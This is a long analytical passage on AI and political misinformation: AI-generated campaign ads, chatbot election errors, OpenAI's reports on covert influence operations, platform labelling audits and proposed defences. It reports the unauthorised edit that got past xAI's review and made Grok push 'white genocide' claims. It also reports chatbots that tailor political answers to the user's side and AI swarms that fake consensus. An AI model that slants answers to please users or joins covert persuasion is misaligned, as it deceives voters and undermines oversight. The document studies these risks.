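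More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they used AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to a patchwork of state laws. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico had to spend time explaining that he had never given the speech.

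Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may influence people even when they know they are watching AI. He also worries that voters will decide they cannot believe anything. Both fears are reasonable, but they concern what voters believe, which spending totals don't measure.

### Whether the ads worked

AI-generated political ads did not sway voters but will probably remain in use, according to Javaid (2026). Republicans ran most of the AI ads and suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won his race.

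These results do not prove that the ads had no effect. The president was unpopular and voters were worried about the cost of living, so Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Measuring the effect would take an experiment like the one with the Texas governor's ads in 2006. To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would also need to test the same ad made with actors or ordinary footage.

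Still, Javaid's conclusion is plausible. Most political ads have very small effects, and an ad made with AI is a short film that, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer a viewer's objections. But an effect too small to show up in a national result could decide a close race, so the midterms show at most that AI ads had no large and obvious effect.

Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning and have a lot left to try. Javaid (2026) adds in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. That may save campaigns from paying to reach people who will never vote for them. It is less likely to make each ad much more persuasive, since personal data made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiments.

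### Chatbots and questions about voting

A chatbot can also mislead voters when nobody intends it to. In 2023 the European research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates.

Early the next year, the AI Democracy Projects, an American research collaboration, tested five leading models on 26 questions that voters might ask. More than 40 election officials and other experts judged about half of the answers inaccurate. The team used the models through developer interfaces, so ordinary users may have received different answers.

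The most visible chatbot error of the 2024 campaign came from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. After Biden withdrew in July, Grok wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states. Users shared the answer widely, and five states' chief election officials complained to Musk that the false information had reached millions of people. The company then made Grok direct people with election questions to a government website. Officials could demand that correction only because users had posted the answer in public. A wrong answer in a private chat reaches one person, but that person may be about to act on it. For example, a false registration deadline can keep someone from voting even if it doesn't change their political opinions.

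Other tests measured how often people could get AI tools to fabricate political content. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to produce misleading election pictures, such as Biden ill in a hospital bed, with four popular image generators, and succeeded in 41% of 160 attempts. Two months later it tried to get six voice-cloning tools to imitate politicians making false statements, and 80% of 240 attempts produced a convincing clip. These tests showed that the companies' safeguards did little to limit how much misleading content people could make, but they did not measure whether anyone would see it.

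Companies have since replaced all these models, and chatbots now routinely search the web before answering. Error rates from 2023 and 2024 therefore don't show how accurate chatbots are in 2026.

### Covert campaigns that few people saw

In May 2024 OpenAI published its first detailed report on covert campaigns that had used its models. The campaigns came from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and none relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns for OpenAI, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped them produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. OpenAI concluded that its models had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audience.

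The company rated them from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised in 2020. Category 1 covers material that stays on one platform and that few real people pick up. Material reaches Category 4 when it spreads from social media to the mainstream press, Category 5 when politicians or celebrities amplify it, and Category 6 when it leads to a policy change or a risk of violence. The scale mostly measures how far a message spreads, so a high rating doesn't prove that anyone believed it.

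Many campaigns stayed at the bottom of the scale. In one Iranian operation, accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military power. OpenAI found that a typical post got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and put the operation in Category 1. A campaign from China tried to stir up opposition to American data centres by exploiting people's worries about energy prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity.

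*Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, examines how AI changed the output of DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from other publications. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as earlier ones. These findings do not measure how many people read the site.

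In November 2023 DCWeekly published its most successful story, a false report that associates of President Zelensky had spent $75 million of American aid on two yachts. The story spread because other people repeated it, including members of Congress who were debating further aid to Ukraine. DCWeekly's rewritten articles had helped by making the site look like a working newspaper, which most of them could do without attracting readers themselves.

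### Seven journalists who did not exist

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes an Iranian campaign that placed articles in existing publications instead of building its own. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write emails offering them to editors. Small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 by four of the invented journalists.

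The same operators also used AI to write batches of social media comments, which drew little response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the comments in Category 2 and the articles in Category 4. The comparison is useful because the same group tried both methods with the same tools and for the same cause. Across the 30 covert campaigns it has exposed since early 2024, OpenAI also found that those that got their material into real media outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

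The main reason is that a publication already has an audience. A new account has no followers, and a platform's software is unlikely to recommend a post that nobody has responded to. If the platform discovers the network, it can delete all the accounts at once. An article in an established outlet reaches the outlet's regular readers, search engines index it, and other sites may republish it. Readers may also assume that an editor has checked the author, which gives the operators credibility they could not have earned themselves.

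The pattern across the 30 campaigns may have other explanations. Operators who can write a publishable article and correspond with an editor may be more skilled than those who post comments in bulk. Some placements are also worth much less than others. One of the invented journalists posted on Daily Kos, an American political site, but in a community section where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff. This was little different from opening a social media account. The count of 100 published articles also omits readership, which could range from a handful to many thousands per article.

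AI probably did more for the Iranian articles than for the comments. Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. This qualifies the argument about distribution, because editors reject clumsy prose, and a tool that improves the prose also improves access to their readers. Producing ten times as many bad articles would not have improved that access.

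Chinese operators had already used a similar route in Latin America. Before the 2024 summit of Pacific leaders in Peru, they used ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles, and news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador often published the results the same day. OpenAI suspects someone paid for some of the placements.

### A fake email in Peru

The Russian campaign in the October report reached further than any other that OpenAI has exposed, and AI played only a small part in it. In May 2026 the operators apparently posed as a regional education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians honour Bandera as a leader of the independence struggle, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish news site then covered it,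 and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

OpenAI put this campaign in Category 5 because a politician had responded publicly. The school event shows that the operators changed what some people did. No one has measured whether Peruvians or Poles thought worse of Ukraine afterwards, and the far-right politician may already have been inclined to agree with the campaign.

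The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They took credit in these reports for events they had nothing to do with, so their claims of influence are unreliable. They also said they ran a think tank in Latin America, whose local researchers seem not to have known they were working for Russians. OpenAI compared this to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet.

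In August 2026 OpenAI exposed another Russian influence campaign. Its report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-styled community of experts in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the campaign used AI to create invented people, profile photos and video clips for the institute, and to remove the language mistakes that used to give such campaigns away. It concludes that AI is speeding up foreign influence campaigns without wholly changing them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, agrees that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

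Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its products do limited harm and that it catches the people who misuse them. The company can also see only the people who use its own models. The Russians in the October case exposed themselves partly by asking ChatGPT to write their paperwork. Operators who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers leave no such record with any AI company.

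## Which of the old adaptations still work against AI

Most of the covert campaigns that OpenAI exposed failed because hardly anyone saw them. Scarce attention protected the public in those cases, and it remains scarce even when AI makes messages easier to write. Other defences depended on things that AI removes, such as the effort of composing a message or the fact that everyone received the same one. The answer therefore differs for each of the six mechanisms.

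### Entry cost

Printing costs and the stamp tax of 1712 kept honest writers out of print as well as liars. AI removes most of the cost of composing a message. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) explains that organisers of fake grassroots campaigns used to choose between scale and secrecy, because getting thousands of posts meant handing out a template, and the repeated wording gave them away. A language model can write thousands of different versions for almost nothing. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that even small models on ordinary computers make it quicker and cheaper to write short political posts in an invented person's voice, although nobody has tested them in a real campaign.

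Effort was also a useful signal of how much a writer cared. A politician who received a carefully argued letter could assume that someone had spent an evening on it. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI content, Ramos (2026) notes that evaluators often rated AI-written application statements and academic papers above human ones. Ramos sees some good in this, because applicants who could pay an editor already had the same advantage.

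AI has not given people more time to read, and platforms decide much of what they see. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* describes how LinkedIn began showing machine-made posts to fewer people in the summer of 2026 and Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in one of its feeds. YouTube had closed 16 channels in January under its policy against "inauthentic content". Those channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views between them, so easily produced material can still win a huge audience before a platform acts.

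Making accounts harder to get could partly make up for the effort that writing no longer takes. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) suggests small subscription fees and digital credentials that prove an account belongs to a person without revealing which one. At a dollar a month, a real user would pay $12 a year and the owner of 10,000 fake accounts would pay $120,000, which would stop a prankster but not a government. Like the stamp tax, a fee would also exclude some honest people. The paper also points out that millions of people have no identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts.

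### Chokepoints

German ministers kept Hitler off the radio until he gained control of it in a single day, and American station owners removed Coughlin by refusing to sell him airtime. Both methods worked because there were few transmitters. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can still ban a user, but once somebody has downloaded a model, its maker can neither take it back nor see what it writes. Social media platforms can still delete posts, so public material is now controlled most effectively where it is distributed.

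People who ask chatbots questions depend on a new chokepoint, the handful of companies that make the popular ones. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about other things. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes Grok answering a question about a baseball player's salary by discussing the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

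xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's statement, which Arab News quotes in *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025). The company already reviewed changes to Grok's instructions, but it admitted that somebody had got round the review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports.

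One edit changed Grok's answers for everyone who used it. A newspaper owner would have needed the help of reporters and printers to do the same to a paper. The incident doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about South Africa. The edit was so clumsy that users noticed at once, and because Grok was replying in public, they could compare what they had seen.

A subtler slant would be harder to catch. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) examines how models respond to matching requests about the left and the right. A model may add caveats for only one side, or scrutinize one side's ideas more severely. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the bias is visible only across many answers.

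*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured how six AI systems' answers varied with the user's politics in 7,500 scripted conversations. Each scripted user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked about an issue and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took the side of whoever was asking, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users a direct answer 35% of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer.

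All six chatbots agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They were able to go along with people, so their restraint on politics must come from how companies train and instruct them. Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok. The older one accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but the newer one no longer did so for liberals, and users had no easy way to find out about the change.

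Nobody can take over all chatbots in a day, the way the German government took over radio, because the companies made different choices. That protection would weaken if most people came to rely on one assistant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues for offering users several different chatbot personas, but concedes that there is little research on whether these would reduce bias or manipulation. Companies could also publish their chatbots' instructions, as xAI began to do after the South Africa edit, and let outsiders see every change. That would have exposed the edit, but it would not expose a slant that a model acquired in training.

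### Source reputation

*The Daily Courant* earned trust in 1702 by naming its sources. AI makes it easy to exploit someone else's reputation or invent one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes fake videos from India's 2024 election campaign that showed two film actors endorsing a party. The Iranian operators who invented seven journalists got real editors to back those false identities.

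AI search may do more lasting damage to reputation than impersonation does. A traditional search engine lists links, and the reader chooses a publisher. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) explains that a generative search engine combines passages from several sites into a single answer, so many readers never visit the sites. Friedmann cites estimates of lost traffic of 15% to more than 30%, and a report that ten technology publications lost between 30 and 90% of their visits from Google. Some of these figures come from marketing consultants, and other changes to search may have contributed to the losses. A publisher spends money on checking facts because readers come back to it. Readers who don't know where a fact came from can't reward the publisher for accuracy or blame it for an error.

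### Content credentials and labels

The main technical remedy is the content credential, a cryptographically signed record of how a camera or an AI tool created a file. The device or tool attaches the record when it creates the file. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature, which won't match if someone has altered the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains the standard.

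Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, assess the method for Microsoft, which helped found the coalition. They stress that a valid credential shows only who signed the file and what the signer claimed, not whether the content is true. Taking a screenshot removes the record, so they recommend adding an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound that can lead back to a stored copy of the record. They conclude that ordinary offline cameras cannot produce highly trustworthy credentials unless manufacturers build secure hardware into them. Text is even harder to authenticate because paraphrasing can remove a watermark.

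The same report warns of "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. For example, someone could make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph of a crime so that a platform labels the whole picture as AI-made. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is more critical of the C2PA standard. It finds that the standard guarantees only the detection of tampering with the credential and certain parts of the file, and does not guarantee that two checking programs will agree about the same file.

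Platforms have been slow to use the signals they already receive. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, put 516 posts on five platforms in 2025 and found that all five repeatedly failed to label AI content. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

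Partial labelling can mislead. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform never labels a real one as AI-made. If it labels 67% of the AI pictures, about a quarter of the unlabelled ones are AI-made. At Instagram's rate of 14%, the share is 46%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the absence of a label. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that viewers may take a credible record of where a picture came from as proof that its content is true.

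Advertisers disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports Resemble AI's study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. The result should be treated with caution because Resemble AI sells detection software and its detector makes errors, but even if half of the flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be only about 0.1%.

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required people who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes an exception for text that a person has substantially reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. The exception resembles the English Parliament's 1642 order that pamphlets carry an author's name.

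Meta announced on 2 December that it would limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether the company will enforce the rule. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X had begun testing automatic labels the month before.

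Better enforcement would catch careless and honest users more often than deceivers, who can choose tools that leave no mark. Credentials look more promising for authentic material. If a news agency signs its photographs, other editors can confirm that a picture came from the agency, even if nobody can identify every fake. Signing strengthens existing reputations but does little for a bystander who films a massacre on a cheap phone.

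### Shared exposure

Rival newsbooks of the 1640s could dispute each other's reports, but a private conversation with a chatbot leaves no public text for a rival to answer. A fact-checker must first find out what the chatbot has been telling people, and its answers may vary from user to user. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. A journalist who tested it only in English would have missed most of the refusals.

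Public chatbots are still easier to examine than a whispered rumour, because anyone can put the same question to them hundreds of times. Outsiders cannot do this with a chatbot that a campaign runs for selected voters, or with an assistant whose answers depend on years of one person's private conversations.

Advertising already has a partial solution. Facebook opened a public archive of political ads in 2018, and EU law now requires the largest platforms to keep searchable archives of all their ads. A rival can look up what a campaign showed to voters, who paid for it and roughly how many people saw it. Archives are possible because an ad is a fixed message that a platform can store, and they restore some of the shared exposure that is lost when ads are aimed at narrow groups.

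Each conversation with a chatbot is different, and an archive of conversations would expose what people asked in private. A law could instead require campaigns to file the instructions they give their chatbots and the claims the chatbots make most often. Nobody has tested such a rule, and it would work only for campaigns that admit to using a chatbot.

EU law also gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest platforms. Kunst and colleagues want to use this kind of access to study coordinated campaigns, and to make the firms that organise them register as political committees. For chatbots, the most practical substitute so far is an audit like Timoneda's, which any company or outside group could repeat after each release. Such an audit can show how a system responds to scripted conservative or liberal users, but not how often real people ask about politics or what a chatbot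 tells users it has a lot of information about. To study those, researchers would also need anonymised summaries of real conversations.

### Personal networks and AI swarms

Voters in Erie County in 1940 often said other people had helped them decide, and Nazi broadcasts seem to have had less effect where Jews and their neighbours had long lived in peace. Online, software may be running some of the accounts that look like people agreeing with each other.

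Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The paper's central argument is that these swarms can create false agreement. Agents join different communities, learn how the members talk and promote the same idea in each. People take cues from what their peers seem to think, so some adopt the idea and repeat it, adding real voices to the invented ones.

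One operator running many accounts can mislead a reader even if no single post is persuasive. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes that people are 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true. Five independent endorsements would raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one operator runs all five accounts and would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, the endorsements are not evidence, and the reader should have stayed at 50%. Experiments on single chatbots do not measure this kind of error.

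In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people solved problems and wrote stories in live group chats of three, without being told that some teammates were AI. Afterwards they judged 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones to be AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Software could accurately tell the two apart by their writing, but people mostly relied on impressions such as speed and fluency, which were poor guides.

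The teammates in the experiment were strangers in a short chat, and an invented person lacks the shared history of an old friend. People also trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones (5.2 versus 5.5 on a seven-point scale). The experiment shows that AI can pass as a peer, but it did not test whether several AI peers can change someone's politics.

Kunst and colleagues describe leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm whose system profiles political targets and generates messages for them. The documents link it to campaigns against the Hong Kong protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election. Another product, LogiVote, writes a different comment for each supporter to post from their own account, and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues call this practice "cyborg propaganda". Platforms would struggle to ban it because the accounts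 belong to real people who chose to post. It is still unknown whether it changes opinions.

Fully autonomous swarms remain a prediction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that any are running influence campaigns at scale, and expect people working with AI to be the more immediate problem. Swarms might run millions of small experiments on the public, wear down trust in courts and election officials, or fill the web with propaganda that later models learn from, but these are predictions too. A pro-Russian network called Pravda already copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, apparently so that AI companies' software will collect them. This is stronger evidence of its operators' intentions than of their success.

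The forecast may underestimate how hard it is to find an audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign was weak partly because human labour was limited. But the campaign's posts also went mainly to committed Republicans who already agreed with them, and more labour alone would not have changed that. AI swarms would need to win acceptance in communities where people are still undecided.

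Being offline offers only partial protection. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that this limits how many people an AI swarm could reach directly. But the people online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders. If they mistook a fake consensus for public opinion, they could repeat it on the radio or in conversation, and listeners would have no clue where it came from.

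Platforms can look for unusual coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. The detection software's accuracy in the group-chat experiment is encouraging, but an operator who knew how it worked could train agents to avoid it. Meeting people in person remains a better way to check that they exist, though their beliefs may still be false.

### Learned scepticism

Large investors learned to discount advice from stock analysts with a conflict of interest. People mostly cannot apply the same habit to AI-generated content, because they cannot tell when they are looking at it.

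Ramos collected 34 estimates of how accurately people recognise AI content. Only eight were clearly better than chance: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text. But many of the studies had fewer than 30 judges, so they could have missed a moderate ability. Accuracy also depends on the tool that made the content. In one study, people recognised 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from one recent generator.

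People may not realise how bad they are at identifying AI-generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that they remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them.

Readers can therefore end up suspecting mostly real people. If one account in ten in a discussion were AI, and readers judged accounts as they did in the group-chat experiment, they would correctly accuse 3.2% of all accounts of being AI and wrongly accuse 24.8%, so about nine in ten of the accused would be human.

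People can be sceptical of a source without being able to spot AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, and the share of people who gave up their original view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued more.

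Doubt about a source thus still protects people from persuasion, and a rival politician can create that doubt in a few sentences. But an accusation of bias works whether or not it is fair. The chatbot in this experiment had instructions to be truthful, and the warning made people harder to correct.

Doubt can also protect liars. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain by calling true stories fake. In five experiments in 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 Americans learned of real scandals over politicians' offensive remarks. Some then saw an invented reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it had become to tell what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

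When the report was in writing, the two replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 SD compared with saying nothing. Even supporters of the other party became more favourable. In the experiment that measured belief most clearly, 44% of people who saw no reply thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36% of those who saw one. When the report was on video, the replies had a detectable effect in only one of four tests. The replies did not reduce general trust in the media compared with silence. In a further experiment, fact-checking could cancel the politician's gain.

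It is less certain that AI has made lying more useful to politicians. Calling a story misinformation worked better than apologising, by 0.10 standard deviations, but its advantage over a plain denial was only 0.06 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Politicians could always deny a story, but AI may have weakened the protection that video gave against false denials. The participants answered before convincing AI video was widely available, so the results are weak evidence about how people would react to a filmed scandal now.

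People do not always believe a politician who blames AI for a damaging recording. In Sudan, the politician Ardol dismissed one as AI-made, arguing that samples of the speakers' voices were easy to find. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments under his post and found that most of those who discussed the question rejected his explanation. They thought AI could not produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang. Commenters may not represent the wider public, and their reasoning will become less reliable as models improve.

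### Cheaper checking and familiar sources

AI also makes claims easier to check than any earlier medium did. A reader who doubts a statistic can ask a chatbot to find the original report and explain it in a minute or two, help that a seventeenth-century reader who doubted a letter from Ireland did not have. Chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, more than a third of people who received no warning gave up a mistaken economic belief after three exchanges.

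*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that relying on AI to check facts is circular. People can know that a system is right to flag a claim as false only if they know the system is reliable, which requires knowing that the claims it flags are false. The paper favours a variety of human intermediaries who contest one another's judgements. People can partly avoid the circularity by testing a system on questions whose answers they can confirm in other ways, such as election dates or court records. The objection is stronger for disputed questions, and it is a good reason not to let one company's chatbot settle them.

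When doubtful material becomes common, people may also return to publishers they know. In an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI images. Those readers then trusted news slightly less, including the paper's own, but they visited its website 2.5% more often and were less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is direct evidence that people fall back on a known source, though the participants already read a serious newspaper. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think a similar return to established outlets is possible, and warn that it could also make it harder for people without an established name to be heard.

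The two hopes partly conflict. If people check claims by asking a chatbot instead of visiting the publisher, the publisher loses the income that pays for reporting, and the chatbot eventually has less reliable material to use. Payments from AI companies to publishers could ease the problem, but they would favour large publishers with material that AI companies want to buy.

### Decades and months

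Friedrich Spee's attack on the witch trials appeared 144 years after the *Malleus*. American radio took 14 years to get Coughlin off the air, and an international court took nine to convict the men behind RTLM. AI companies can change how their models behave within months, and the instructions they give them within minutes.

Legislation is the slowest response. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the duty to disclose deepfakes took effect more than five years later. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* reports that the voluntary code on labelling AI content came out in June 2026. That was less than two months before the duty applied. Companies with older AI generators had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

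Research also lags behind the technology. Ramos counted at least 16 studies from the first three months of 2026 on how well people detect AI-generated content, but each takes months to run and publish, and by then people are using newer models. AI image generators no longer draw hands badly, so a school that teaches pupils to look for that error isn't preparing them for current images.

Companies can move faster when they want to. Between Indicator's audits of October 2025 and March 2026, every platform except Instagram increased the share of AI content it labelled. xAI reversed the change to Grok within hours. But fast fixes are also easy to undo, and some don't last. A new owner of Twitter dismissed many of its moderators. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one.

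Adaptations that depend on how AI content looks or sounds will need constant replacement. Those that depend on knowing who is speaking, who paid and who will answer for mistakes should last longer, because better models do not make them obsolete. They also took the longest to build in the past.

| Mechanism | Past record | Pressure from AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Kept out some liars and many honest people | Text, voices and images are nearly free, but attention is not | Strong on falling costs, moderate on attention as a limit |
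| Chokepoints | Silenced extremists or their opponents, depending on who was in charge | Downloadable models escape control, while a few companies can change what millions are told | Strong that one edit can change a chatbot's answers, none on lasting effects on beliefs |
| Source reputation | Slowly rewarded accuracy, but failed when respected sources endorsed errors | Impersonation is cheap, and AI answers separate facts from their publishers | Strong that labelling is patchy, moderate on lost traffic, weak on public trust |
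| Shared exposure | Let rivals expose false reports, with less effect on settled beliefs | Private answers vary between users and leave nothing to rebut | Strong in scripted audits, weak on real conversations |
| Personal networks | Checked falsehoods in some places and spread them in others | Artificial peers can fake agreement | Good that people fail to spot them in chats, no clear evidence of autonomous swarms at scale |
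| Learned scepticism | Protected some audiences, but led others to dismiss real atrocities | People detect AI poorly, and politicians can call true evidence fake | Good for written scandals, weak for video now that convincing fakes are common |
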